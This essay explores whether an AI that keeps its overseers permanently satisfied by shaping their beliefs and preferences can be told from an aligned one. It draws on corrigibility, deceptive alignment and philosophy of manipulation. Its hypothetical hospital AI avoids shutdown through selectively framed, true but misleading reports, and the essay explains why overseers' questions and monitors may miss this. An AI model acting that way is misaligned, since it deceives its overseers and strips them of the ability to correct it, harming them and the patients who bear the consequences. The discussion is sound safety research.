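# Indefinitely satisfied overseers: can an aligned AI be told from one that manipulates successfully?

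## The case of the permanently satisfied overseer

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Much of it concerns overseers, the people or groups with the authority and means to judge an AI, correct it or shut it down, such as a company's engineers, a regulator or the board of a public service. Overseers usually step in when they notice something they dislike. The permanently satisfied overseer is a hypothetical case in which this never happens. The overseers approve of the AI's conduct for as long as they exist and never want to correct it, and the AI never openly disobeys them. They might be satisfied because the AI serves them well, or because it has shaped what they believe and want.

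### Two AIs that run hospitals

Imagine two identical countries that each put an AI in charge of their public hospitals. The AI sets rotas and budgets, decides the order in which hospitals treat patients, and writes a yearly report for a health board. The board reads the report, gives the AI instructions for the next year, and votes on whether to keep it running. The board also has a working off switch. In both countries, the AI accepts every instruction and the board votes every year to keep it running.

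In the first country, the AI is trying to do what the board wants. When infections rise at a rural hospital, the AI opens the report with that fact and sets out what the remedies would cost. When the board proposes to close a maternity ward because it has misread the birth figures, the AI points out the mistake, but closes the ward if the board still wants to. In some years the news is bad, and the board approves anyway because it can see how the AI dealt with it.

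In the second country, the AI's own goal is to get as many patients through the hospitals each day as it can, regardless of what happens to them afterwards. It never writes a false sentence, but it puts waiting times on the first page of the report and readmissions in an appendix. The board visits the wards that the AI suggests. In the first year, the members ask for better survival and shorter waits. After several years of reports in which the AI treats waiting times as the mark of a good hospital, they ask mostly for shorter waits. By the tenth year, they ask for exactly the throughput that the AI was aiming for, and the readmission figures would not concern them even if someone read them aloud.

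The second AI manipulates its overseers successfully. It secures their lasting approval by improperly shaping their beliefs or preferences, and nobody ever finds out. For now, manipulation means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about exactly what counts.

The AI uses both deception and preference shaping. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief, and well-chosen true statements can do it. In year two, for example, the board falsely believes that discharged patients are doing fine. Preference shaping changes what a person wants. By year ten the AI may no longer need to deceive anyone about the hospitals, because the board could learn every figure in the appendix and still approve. The board's only remaining false belief might be about the AI's motives.

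### Why an AI might prefer contented overseers

The second AI in the example need not bear the board any ill will. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that maximises some goal U although its programmers meant it to have a different goal, U*. If the programmers replace U with U*, the agent will stop promoting U, which is a loss as measured by U. So the agent has a reason to prevent the change and, for the same reason, to avoid shutdown. A capable enough agent could disable the shutdown code, physically block the shutdown button, build other agents that have no button, or psychologically manipulate the programmers so that they don't press it.

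Manipulating the programmers has an obvious advantage over other ways of preventing shutdown. People can discover a jammed off switch, and a failed attempt to jam it gives them an excellent reason to intervene. People who are content do not use the switch, and they may also put the AI in charge of more hospitals.

The 2015 paper contains a small model of this trade-off. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. Let *v* be the value, by the agent's own goal, of carrying on undisturbed, *c* the value of being shut down, and *p* the probability that nobody presses the button. A manipulative action costs the agent an amount χ and raises *p* by δ. The action pays whenever

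δ × (*v* − χ − *c*) > *p* × χ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *v* is 100, *c* is 0 and *p* is 0.9. If the agent doesn't manage the board, its expected value is 90. If managing the board lowers *v* by 2 and raises *p* to 0.99, its expected value is 0.99 × 98, or about 97, so it manipulates. It would stop only if managing the board lowered *v* by more than about 9. For the hospital AI the reduction is probably small, since it has to write the report anyway.

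Soares and colleagues caution that actions of this form need not be manipulative. An agent might spend extra effort on making a new subsystem safe, and that effort might reassure its programmers. The AI in the first country also lowers its chance of being switched off by running good hospitals. The AIs in both countries go to some trouble to keep the board happy, so we can't use that fact to tell them apart.

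If the value of shutdown, *c*, is set too high in an attempt to remove the incentive, the agent gains by getting itself shut down, if necessary by doing harm until somebody presses the button. A technique called utility indifference balances the two sides, so that the agent expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that an agent built on the version they examine acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which has odd results. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so that simply watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it counts only the cases where the button stays unpressed, which are all heads, and calculates a value of 10. Such an agent also wouldn't give up any value to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button. Soares and colleagues left the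 problem open.

All of this assumes an agent that pursues a goal of its own across time. In an essay also called *Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) doubts that powerful AIs have to be like that. He describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it stop when told to. It switches off because the overseer prefers it to, without needing a delicate balance of incentives. He also expects such an agent to predict fairly easily that people object to an action chosen because it manipulates them. This is a fair reason to think the second hospital AI is avoidable. The argument is weaker once the AI has shaped the board, because by year ten the board might well say it is delighted with whatever the AI proposes.

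### What corrigibility requires

An AI is corrigible, roughly, if it lets its overseers correct it or shut it down and neither resists nor manipulates them. Soares and colleagues set at least four requirements for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
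4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

The second hospital AI easily meets the first requirement, because nobody ever tries to turn it off. It can also keep the switch in good repair. But it fails the second requirement, because it manipulates its overseers. Whether it meets the fourth is arguable, because the switch works but the people who would have used it no longer want to. So an AI that never resists its overseers can still be incorrigible by the 2015 definition.

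The same paper separately lists five conditions for the goal of an agent with a shutdown button. The goal must reward shutting down when someone presses the button, give the agent no reason to prevent or cause a press, ensure that any agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise leave it to pursue its ordinary task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an agent around these conditions, with components for deference, a working switch, low impact and the task itself, plus a component for truthfulness. The truthfulness component gives full marks if every sentence the AI says is true of the world and of its own observations. On that component alone, the second hospital AI would get full marks.

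Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an assistant can defer to its overseers and still do net harm, or defy them and do good. His proof that his own design leaves people no worse off assumes a vigilant human who switches the AI off whenever that is better on the available information. A board that has come to want throughput no longer has a reason to switch it off.

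Soares and colleagues reject a penalty for manipulation as a solution. An agent with the wrong goal still gains if its programmers believe the goal is right, so the penalty leads it to look for ways to influence them that the written definition of deception doesn't cover. It could, for example, give them a report made up entirely of true sentences. For this reason, *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines corrigible agents as those with no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. This definition excludes an AI that would manipulate its operators if the penalty were lower.

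Christiano's version of corrigibility requires more. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, keep him informed, help him clarify his own preferences and leave him in effective control. The second hospital AI does nearly the opposite on each count. Anthropic makes a related demand in the constitution for its Claude models, published on 21 January 2026. As Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, one of its aims is for Claude to be "broadly safe". The phrase refers to not undermining human oversight.

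### Deceptive AI and deceptively aligned AI

Alignment, in the sense used so far, concerns what an AI is trying to do, while corrigibility concerns how it takes correction. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition is about motive rather than skill, so an assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned even if she prefers oranges. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano added that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want. He admits that the definition is imprecise, that it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system, and that "what the operator wants" is even harder to define. The hospital case illustrates this last difficulty, because in year ten the second AI delivers precisely what its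 board asks for.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) introduced a narrower idea, deceptive alignment, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It describes an AI that behaves well in training to keep a different goal. In their toy case, trainers want a robot on a small grid to go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B. The robot gets five runs, and the trainers correct wrong moves only in the first two. If it heads for B at once, the trainers correct its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs and then to B, it reaches B three times.

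Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The AI's goal must extend beyond the next round of training. The AI must be able to recognize that training selects for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does.

An AI can deceive people without any of this. The blog post *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* gives the example of an AI that developers reward whenever the balance of a real bank account goes up, and that learns to send strangers fraudulent emails that trick them into wiring money. The AI need not know that it is in training, let alone be hiding a goal from its trainers. A hospital AI that bluffs a drug supplier about a rival offer, with the board's approval, also deceives the supplier and may be perfectly aligned with the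 board. The post treats deceptive alignment as a special case of deception. A commenter agrees that the two are easily confused and lists cases to distinguish. If a model gives its best answers in training purely to keep its goals intact, the commenter calls this goal-guarding, which is not necessarily deception. The commenter calls the model a "schemer", another word for a deceptively aligned AI, only if it goes on to lie about its goals in an evaluation.

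Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) widens the term "deceptive alignment" to cover any AI that has misaligned goals and uses strategic deception to achieve them. It defines strategic deception as attempting to systematically cause a false belief to accomplish some outcome. The wider definition covers oversight after deployment, so it fits the early years of the second hospital AI fairly well, provided that pursuing throughput regardless of the consequences counts as a misaligned goal.

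The 2019 account fits this case less well. In that account, the harm becomes visible when the AI defects, meaning that it stops pretending to be aligned once it no longer fears modification. Hubinger and colleagues do allow that an AI might remove the threat of modification by manipulating its programmers. The hospital AI has done this by manipulating the board into contentment. But the board now asks for what the AI wanted, so the AI has no pretense to drop and its overseers will never see it defect.

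### What to call the second AI, and how to know which one is running

The hospitals raise two questions that are easy to confuse. One is what to call the second AI, and especially whether it is misaligned. The other is how anyone could know which of the two AIs they have.

Suppose everyone on the board agrees that any AI that shapes its overseers' wants in this way is misaligned, however politely it behaves. The members still have ten approving reports and no idea whether the definition applies to their own AI. Rereading the reports will not help if an aligned AI and a manipulative one would have produced the same ones. One of Apollo Research's examples is a model that acts as its designers intend 100% of the time, but only because their controls would catch it otherwise. Apollo still classes this model as deceptively aligned, because the label depends on the model's intention, which its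 conduct never reveals.

Now suppose instead that the board has an instrument that shows every consideration the AI acts on. The board learns that the AI put readmissions in the appendix because the board would have asked for more aftercare if it had seen them first. One member calls that manipulation. Another says that every report has to put something first, that the board has since thought about aftercare and doesn't want more, and that the AI is giving them what they want. The two members agree on all the facts about the AI. Apollo Research encounters the same difficulty in a much smaller example, which it lists as an edge case. A user asks an AI to book a flight to Canada. The AI wants him to go to Germany, so it books a flight there and falsely tells him that there were no flights to Canada. He is happy because he likes both countries. The example specifies what the AI knew, wanted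 and did, but it is still awkward to classify.

The evidence the board needs depends on which answer is right. If misalignment is a matter of what an AI is trying to do, as Christiano holds, the board needs evidence about the AI's motives. If it lies in how the board's own wants have changed, the minutes of the first year's meeting may be more useful than any inspection of the AI, since they would show what the board wanted then.

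## Manipulation and how it differs from legitimate influence

The two board members who disagree about the appendix could begin with the ordinary meaning of "manipulation", though it is loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ways Irving might get Tonya to choose X over Y. He might do her a small favour so that she feels she owes him, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his advice. He might also play on something about Y that frightens her, or threaten to sulk if she picks it. Most people would call at least some of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common, since the favour may be a real kindness and he makes the threat to sulk openly.

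Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, broadly describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Sound arguments and armed threats can also do this, and philosophers disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from them.

We can test each of their accounts on a well-meaning manipulator and on an AI with no clear intentions. Suppose first that a health ministry, wanting to save lives, changes a form so that people become organ donors unless they object. Registrations rise sharply because people tend to leave defaults alone. Suppose next that developers train a report-writing program on years of a hospital board's votes. The program puts waiting times on the first page because reports like that won approval. When the developers look inside it, they find nothing resembling a plan to influence the board.

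### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote this definition and agree that secrecy is probably essential. They count influence that a person knows about as persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and as coercion if she doesn't.

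This does not account for Irving's sulking. Tonya knows what he is doing and does not welcome it, but it is hardly coercion. Under the definition Carroll and colleagues cite, coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option, which a friend's bad mood rarely does.

It is also unclear how much has to be hidden for influence to be covert. People may not know how a system makes its decisions, how developers trained it, or even that it is running. If ignorance of its workings is enough, both hospital AIs influence their boards covertly, since no board member could follow how either one writes a report. If there must be a hidden reason for arranging the report in a certain way, only the AI that wants throughput is covert. The ministry's form is in plain view, though few people will think about why it has that default. The report-writing program has no hidden reason, but its influence could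 easily go unnoticed. Asking the board members wouldn't settle much because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people can be mistaken about how a system works, and the question itself may prompt them to answer yes.

On another account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. This fits some of the cruder examples, such as frightening somebody until she stops thinking, but it doesn't fit the hospital board very well. The members read the first page carefully, draw sensible conclusions from it, and vote accordingly, so the AI depends on their ability to reason. A politician who quotes the Bible so that religious voters will think he shares their faith also depends on their reasoning, since they have to infer his faith from the quotations. The account is also too broad. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may give smokers no new information and still change their behaviour, but many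 people would hesitate to call it manipulation.

Noggle proposed an account in 1996 that avoids some of these difficulties. He sees manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Irving manipulates Tonya if he tries to make her more afraid of Y than he thinks the danger warrants. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and says it escapes the counterexamples to accounts based on hidden influence or bypassed reason, but rejects it. The difficulty for AI is that the account relies on the manipulator's own standards. The report-writing program may have no view about what the board ought to believe or want, in which case it can't be tricking anyone on this account. An AI that sincerely accepts bad standards can't be tricking anyone by following them,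 either.

Defining manipulation as exploiting a weakness fits the ministry's form better, because the form relies on the effort it takes to change a default. The definition also covers a case from Carroll and colleagues, in which a recommender system steers people into a long series of videos and they keep watching because they have already put in so many hours. If "exploiting" only means benefiting from a weakness, the system doesn't need a plan, but then the definition covers nearly all influence. For example, board members have limited time and pay most attention to the first page. The AI that pursues throughput benefits from this when it puts waiting times first, and so does the aligned AI when it puts infections first.

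The obvious test for separating those two reports, whether the influence works against somebody's interests, is hard to apply. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. If we compare people with how they were at the start, every change looks like harm, including changes from reading the news. If we compare them with how they would have changed anyway, we have to decide what would have happened without the system. The alternative to a recommender system could be random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's product or no platform at all. The hospital board might have grown fonder of short waits without any AI. We also have to decide whose interests count, because the AI shapes the board members' beliefs while the patients suffer the consequences.

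Under an account based on harm, we can condemn the report-writing program without considering what it intended, but we must acquit the ministry if the new form leaves everybody better off. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that benign persuasion can still use manipulative means, and that there is something wrong with persuasion that bypasses reasoning or consent, even when its goal is desirable. This seems right, because a patient who discovers that her doctor frightened her into a sensible operation has a real complaint even if the operation left her in good health.

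### Incentives and intentions

Carroll and colleagues examine covertness and harm along with the system's incentives and intent, but they do not settle on a definition of manipulation.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. Researchers can represent this with a causal influence diagram, whose arrows show how the system's decisions affect the world and how the world affects whatever the system optimises. The system has an incentive to control some feature of the world if a path runs from its decisions, through that feature, to its reward. For an AI that developers reward for the board's approval, one path runs from the report, through what the board wants, to the vote, whether or not the AI means well.

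An incentive to manipulate isn't enough for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, since a language model can pick up manipulative phrases by imitating novels and internet posts, and a program with random settings could in principle produce a perfectly manipulative report. Treating every incentive to influence people as manipulative wouldn't help much. A program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is useless unless it changes what the pupil believes, and people can also ask a system to influence them.

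Intent is meant to separate deliberate patterns from accidents. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One formal version requires that the system performed the action, that it could have done something else, and that no alternative was better according to its own goals and model of the world. This is difficult to apply to language models because researchers can't directly read their goals or model of the world. An AI might also use different concepts from people, so it could plan to change somebody's mind without representing the plan in those terms.

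Another approach, which doesn't require looking inside the system, counts something as an agent, roughly, if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. The developers could test the report-writing program this way by training it to expect a board that reads the appendix first. If the program then moved the readmission figures to another neglected page, their position would look like a way of managing the board. If it left them in the appendix, their position would look more like a habit.

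Some philosophers require less than this. Carroll and colleagues cite Baron's view that a human manipulator needn't be aware of intending to manipulate, and that pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means is enough. That could cover an AI that pursues high throughput without regard for the effect on the board's judgement. It doesn't obviously cover the program with no plan, because that program has no aim to pursue recklessly. Klenk leaves open how to evaluate influence with no identifiable human intention behind it. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when those systems behave unpredictably.

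### The valet and the billionaire

All of these accounts assume that we could recognise an innocent way of helping someone decide. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong doubts this in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). In his example, an ageing billionaire who is dividing his money among his grandnephews in his will asks his valet to bring him the family photograph albums. He won't have time to look through all of them, so the valet can skew the will by putting a few flattering or unflattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. It would be much better to choose a representative selection, or to ask the billionaire what he cares about and choose photographs relevant to that.

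But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him, or what to do if only a manipulative style of conversation would get the admission. Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but underestimates his decline and is mistaken about what he used to be like. The valet then has to decide which version of him to serve.

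The problem gets worse if the billionaire wants to leave his money to charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could get him to focus on administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or make him care more about animals or less about people like himself. Each of these would fit his current values, and each would leave him with different values.

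Armstrong accepts that some methods are plainly unacceptable, such as trickery, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. An AI could probably learn to avoid them from examples. He objects that this achieves nothing if the AI can lead a person to the same outcome by nicer methods. If it could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation, no list of forbidden methods would be complete. He concludes that we have to judge the AI by comparing what the person ends up doing, believing and valuing with some idealised version of that outcome.

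To make the comparison, the AI must know what the person really values, or at least a range of acceptable answers. It may not need every detail, since it could learn that the person ought to value whatever is in a certain safe without knowing what the safe contains. But Armstrong thinks the AI would still have to do almost all the work of establishing human values and might as well then pursue them directly, so asking it to leave people in control would add little.

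The argument about lists depends on how persuasive the AI is. In the model by Soares and colleagues, the AI manipulates its programmers only if doing so is easy enough. Forbidding the easy methods makes manipulation harder, which might be enough to prevent it in an AI with ordinary powers of persuasion. An AI that could persuade anyone within an hour would still find it easy. Armstrong himself is working on partial measures, such as making an AI indifferent to certain effects on people. He expects these, at best, to turn its influence into a random walk instead of a push towards a goal.

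Judging by outcomes also has the same weakness as the account based on harm. A valet who tricks the billionaire into leaving his money to the charity he would have chosen on ideal reflection has still manipulated him. An honest valet who gives good advice hasn't manipulated his employer, even if the employer listens and then makes a foolish will.

### Asking the AI what it is trying to achieve

Paul Christiano replied to Armstrong in the comments on the essay. He agreed that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely. But he thought we could also ask what an AI is trying to achieve, so we don't have to choose between the surface features of its behaviour and its long-term outcomes. Suppose his AI talks to him in order to make him value X. He would have said no if asked beforehand whether he wanted it to do this without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation was.

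He then describes a test in which he asks the AI, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If the AI replies that it is trying to get him to believe X, he tells it that it must have misunderstood, because it shouldn't try to influence his beliefs in ways he doesn't currently endorse and should be conservative about doing so. A corrigible AI changes its behaviour. Another AI might ignore the instruction or lie about its purpose, but that would be a more brazen failure than the original conversation. If it gives a dishonest or unrepresentative answer, he can ask related questions, and he is likely to notice that the answers don't fit together unless the AI invents further answers to support the first one.

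Christiano thinks that after a series of such tests, the AI must either be behaving corrigibly or be undermining his understanding in some sophisticated way, such as through elaborate lies. He likes this as the basis of a definition because it combines a concrete test with a clear distinction. The definition could be reasonable even if people rarely carried out the test.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, also thinks the difference lies in the AI's motives. He thinks almost anything the valet says about charities is acceptable if the valet has no ulterior motive. In his view, the valet may tell the billionaire to concentrate on administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not because this makes the charities easier for the AI to evaluate. Ideally, the AI would list the approaches that could convince the billionaire and ask which he would endorse. Shah concedes that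 we lack a good definition of an AI's motives and a good way of testing them, though he expects both problems to be tractable.

This account handles the kind manipulator better than the others do. We can ask people whether they mind that a ministry sets the default because it expects most of them not to change it. If they don't mind, the arrangement begins to look like ordinary administration. If they object and the ministry carries on secretly, they have a complaint even though the policy saves lives. The account is harder to apply to the report-writing program, since "What are you trying to achieve?" may have no true answer. The program might produce a fluent reply unrelated to why the waiting times are on page one.

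Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but he had two reservations. First, it doesn't help much when the AI has to work out what somebody's preferences are, as in the charity example. Second, it relies heavily on the AI managing to inform the person, and an AI with a reason to manipulate could easily mislead him with true answers. If the valet's AI were asked what it is trying to achieve, it might truthfully reply that it wants to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specifies. Carroll and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which someone who wants you to stay off a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

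The hospital AI could do the same. If the board asked why readmissions were in the appendix, it could truthfully reply that the board had asked about waiting times more often. Christiano's definition would still count this as a failure, because the AI chose its answer to undermine the board's understanding. But true answers are consistent with one another, so the inconsistencies he expects a questioner to notice might never appear. His test is therefore more convincing as a definition of manipulation than as a way to detect it. Zhu had a related doubt in *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*. He couldn't see how things would work out if overseers inspected only the AI's justifications for its actions. Christiano answered that overseers could also examine the actions themselves and probe how the AI would behave in hypothetical situations.

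### An honest adviser with a bias

Wei Dai, who often writes about philosophical problems in AI, described a case in which an AI answers every question honestly. It tells Christiano that, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, he probably should value X, although he currently doesn't. It says this will matter soon and offers to set out the most important arguments on both sides so that he can decide. The AI is sincere, but it gives too much weight to some types of argument and too little to others. It also tries to make the arguments easy to understand, which has the side effect of making them very convincing. Christiano could question it for as long as he liked, detect nothing wrong, and end up believing in the wrong X.

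By most of the accounts, this AI would not be manipulating him. It announces what it is doing, appeals to his reason and hopes to find no weakness in it. By Noggle's account it isn't tricking him, since it sincerely thinks the beliefs it encourages are correct. It would count as manipulation by Armstrong's comparison with an ideal outcome, and also by an account based on harm if the new values were bad for him.

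Christiano accepted that this could happen, and said people can also reach wrong answers to moral questions on their own. He wanted an AI that tries to help people in the way they want, and therefore takes care over irreversible commitments, not one that makes moral error impossible. If people's values change, he said, the AI should go by their current values and influence them only as they would like. Dai replied that small mistakes about how people want their values to change could compound. Many people have only a vague idea of what changes they want, so the AI's own tendencies would largely decide the result. Dai wanted the AI to be as competent in philosophy as in technology and persuasion, though he didn't ask that it never err.

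They eventually agreed that these are real problems and that corrigibility alone doesn't solve them, though Christiano thought them less urgent. He also doubted that AI was special in this respect. New kinds of work, compulsory schooling and weaker family ties have changed people's values over the last few centuries, and he found it plausible that people would endorse less of that change than of whatever change AI brings about.

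It seems best to call Dai's case a mistake and keep "manipulation" for something closer to what Christiano describes, where an AI chooses how to influence someone because of an effect that the person would refuse if they knew about it. This definition fits the second hospital AI in its early years, when the board would certainly have objected to the reason for the appendix. It also means that a hospital board could be content for decades with an AI that neither manipulates it nor leads it to a good understanding of medicine. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises the opposite problem, that a corrigible AI would often have to accept "correction" from people who are wrong about very important matters. A philosophically better AI would therefore not necessarily produce better decisions.

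### The superintelligent messiah

In a 2018 thought experiment, Zhu, who writes online as zhukeepa, took the honest adviser to an extreme. He imagined a wise and charismatic messiah who sincerely tries to help his followers, listens to criticism, is open about his intentions, and helps people understand what they want. The messiah never has to restrict anyone, because people are so eager to follow him. He might also think they should all drink cyanide together, and they might happily agree.

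The AI version begins with humanity close to destroying itself. Researchers build an AI that tries to act only in ways its operators would approve of. It defuses the crisis, cures diseases and lets people upload their minds into a virtual world, which nine in ten eventually do. The uploaded people ask for better and better experiences until all of them have chosen to spend eternity in blissful tranquillity. Back on Earth, the last moral philosopher notices that wild animals are suffering and asks the AI to help. It tells him that the uploaded people would have cared about the animals if they had thought about them earlier, but that they now strongly disapprove of interruptions. He protests that they never agreed to this. The AI replies that they knew it was aiming for their approval and endorsed every step, and that it hadn't foreseen the outcome either.

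In the thought experiment, manipulation is not a natural category with a clear boundary. People often influence each other subtly while honestly believing they're only being helpful, and an onlooker might call the same behaviour manipulative. An AI could influence people this way on a vast scale while being completely open.

One commenter objected that this underrates corrigibility, which is supposed to protect people when an AI's intentions are somewhat wrong. A corrigible messiah who poisoned a few followers would stop when somebody told him to. He could do worse by secretly preparing poison for everyone at once, but a messiah who thinks he is helping has no reason to keep it secret. People could still give a corrigible AI terrible orders, but the commenter thought they would be much better off relying on their own wisdom than on the AI's. The commenter also suggested that limiting the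 AI's abilities or confining it to a narrow field might prevent it from corrupting people's judgement. The thought experiment's author accepted much of this and withdrew a claim that the AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men, but he still expected it to influence them in some undesirable direction.

Other commenters argued about what to call such an AI. One said that an AI that deliberately aims at some effect on people is practically the central case that corrigibility exists to exclude, whatever the AI thinks it is doing. Another imagined asking an AI to help him survive. Among other things, the AI converts him to a religion because a church would give him a support group, and its overseers allow this because they consider religious education a form of education. He would call that a failure of corrigibility, but whether the overseers made a mistake depends on where they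 should have drawn the line between education and manipulation.

The word "corrigible" is still used in different ways. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* describes an AI that does everything its human leader orders while shaping which orders it receives, and calls that AI perfectly corrigible. That AI would not meet the 2015 definition.

### The disagreement in 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a distinction experts often draw between manipulation and rational persuasion. Manipulation is influencing someone in order to achieve a goal, without that person's full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest, rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report calls the distinction contentious in practice, because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and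 separate it from legitimate influence.

The user of Dai's honest AI knows the conversation's purpose and endorses the conclusion, but he doesn't fully understand why the arguments are so convincing, because neither he nor the AI has noticed the bias. The wording doesn't specify how much understanding is required, so the conversation could count as either rational persuasion or manipulation.

The problem also affects attempts to prevent manipulation. Training an AI to tell the truth requires a definition of truth, and Bengio and colleagues warn that such training can inadvertently reward deception that is subtler and harder to detect. Developers could instead train an AI to promote people's autonomy or wellbeing, but it would then have to choose between what users want in the moment and what they say they want after more reflection. A program that monitors an AI's output for manipulation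 also needs a definition of manipulation. The program will interfere with teaching and emotional support if the definition is too broad, and will miss reports like the hospital AI's if it is too narrow.

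## Satisfaction when an AI can change what people want

Suppose a hospital board wants short waits and few readmissions. An AI can leave the board satisfied by achieving both, by convincing the board that it has both when it has neither, or by getting the board to stop caring about readmissions, so that the hospitals provide everything it still wants.

Of these, only the false belief involves deception. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* counts a preference as satisfied if what the person wants is actually the case, even if she doesn't know it or feel fulfilled. By that definition, a deceived board is satisfied even though its preferences are not. The same is true of users of the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which gives people convincing illusions of the lives they want. But if the board has stopped caring about readmissions, its preferences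 are satisfied too. We could therefore catch the second hospital AI in year two by comparing what the board wants with what the board actually gets. By year ten, that comparison would show nothing wrong, even though misleading reports had helped to change what the board wanted.

### Adaptive preferences

People adjust their wants to their circumstances even without AI. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes tells himself that they are sour. If he still wants sweet grapes, he is making a mistake, and we could correct it by throwing him one. But if he has stopped wanting grapes, there is no mistake to correct. If welfare is getting what you want, he then loses nothing by going without.

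The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox to describe people who give up a preference because they can't satisfy it. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he thought this happened unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) distinguishes this covert process from deliberate character planning, in which a person knows what he is doing and why, as a Stoic does when he sets out to want less.

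The economist Amartya Sen argued that contentment is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going because people adapt to their circumstances. A person who is ill and underfed can still be happy if she has learned, in his words, "to take pleasure in small mercies". From a report of high satisfaction alone, we can't tell whether it comes from good circumstances or low expectations.

Nussbaum (2001) discussed adaptive preferences in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, part of a symposium on Sen's philosophy. She holds that there are certain things everyone should be able to do or be. As LibreTexts summarises her view, people have adaptive preferences if they don't want these things because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their preferences. The philosopher Serene Khader defines an adaptive preference more exactly, as one that is inconsistent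 with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions bad for her flourishing, and that we don't think she would have formed in good conditions.

The hospital board's preference for throughput doesn't fit Khader's definition very well, because it harms the patients and not the board members. The definition might better fit a patient who has come to think it normal to return to hospital twice a year.

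It is unclear how common adaptive preferences are. Tania Burchardt analysed a study of British people born in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. The development researcher David Clark found only limited support for the adaptation argument and thought the evidence hard to interpret.

If we discount what people say they want, somebody has to decide what replaces it. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, contrasts Sen with the traditional liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable indicator of what they value. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* raises a related worry about theories that respond to adaptation by being stricter about which desires count. The stricter the theory, the more it may encourage policies that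 override people's actual desires.

Khader warns of three mistakes that outsiders make. They may blame someone's psychology for a lack of options, overlook a sensible trade-off between two goods, or fail to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture. She recommends that anyone who suspects an adaptive preference talk to the people concerned and look for a strategy with them. This seems sensible for a development worker in a village, but it is harder to rely on when an AI holds the conversation, because the AI may have caused the preference or may have a reason to replace it with one that is easier to satisfy.

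### A model of changing preferences

In the fable, the fox decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour, but nobody put them out of reach to change what it wanted. An AI that talks to people every day has more direct ways of changing their preferences, and there is some evidence that this can happen without anyone intending it.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But people who talked to the AI became more willing to choose an AI next time, whatever their original choice. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI and away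 from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

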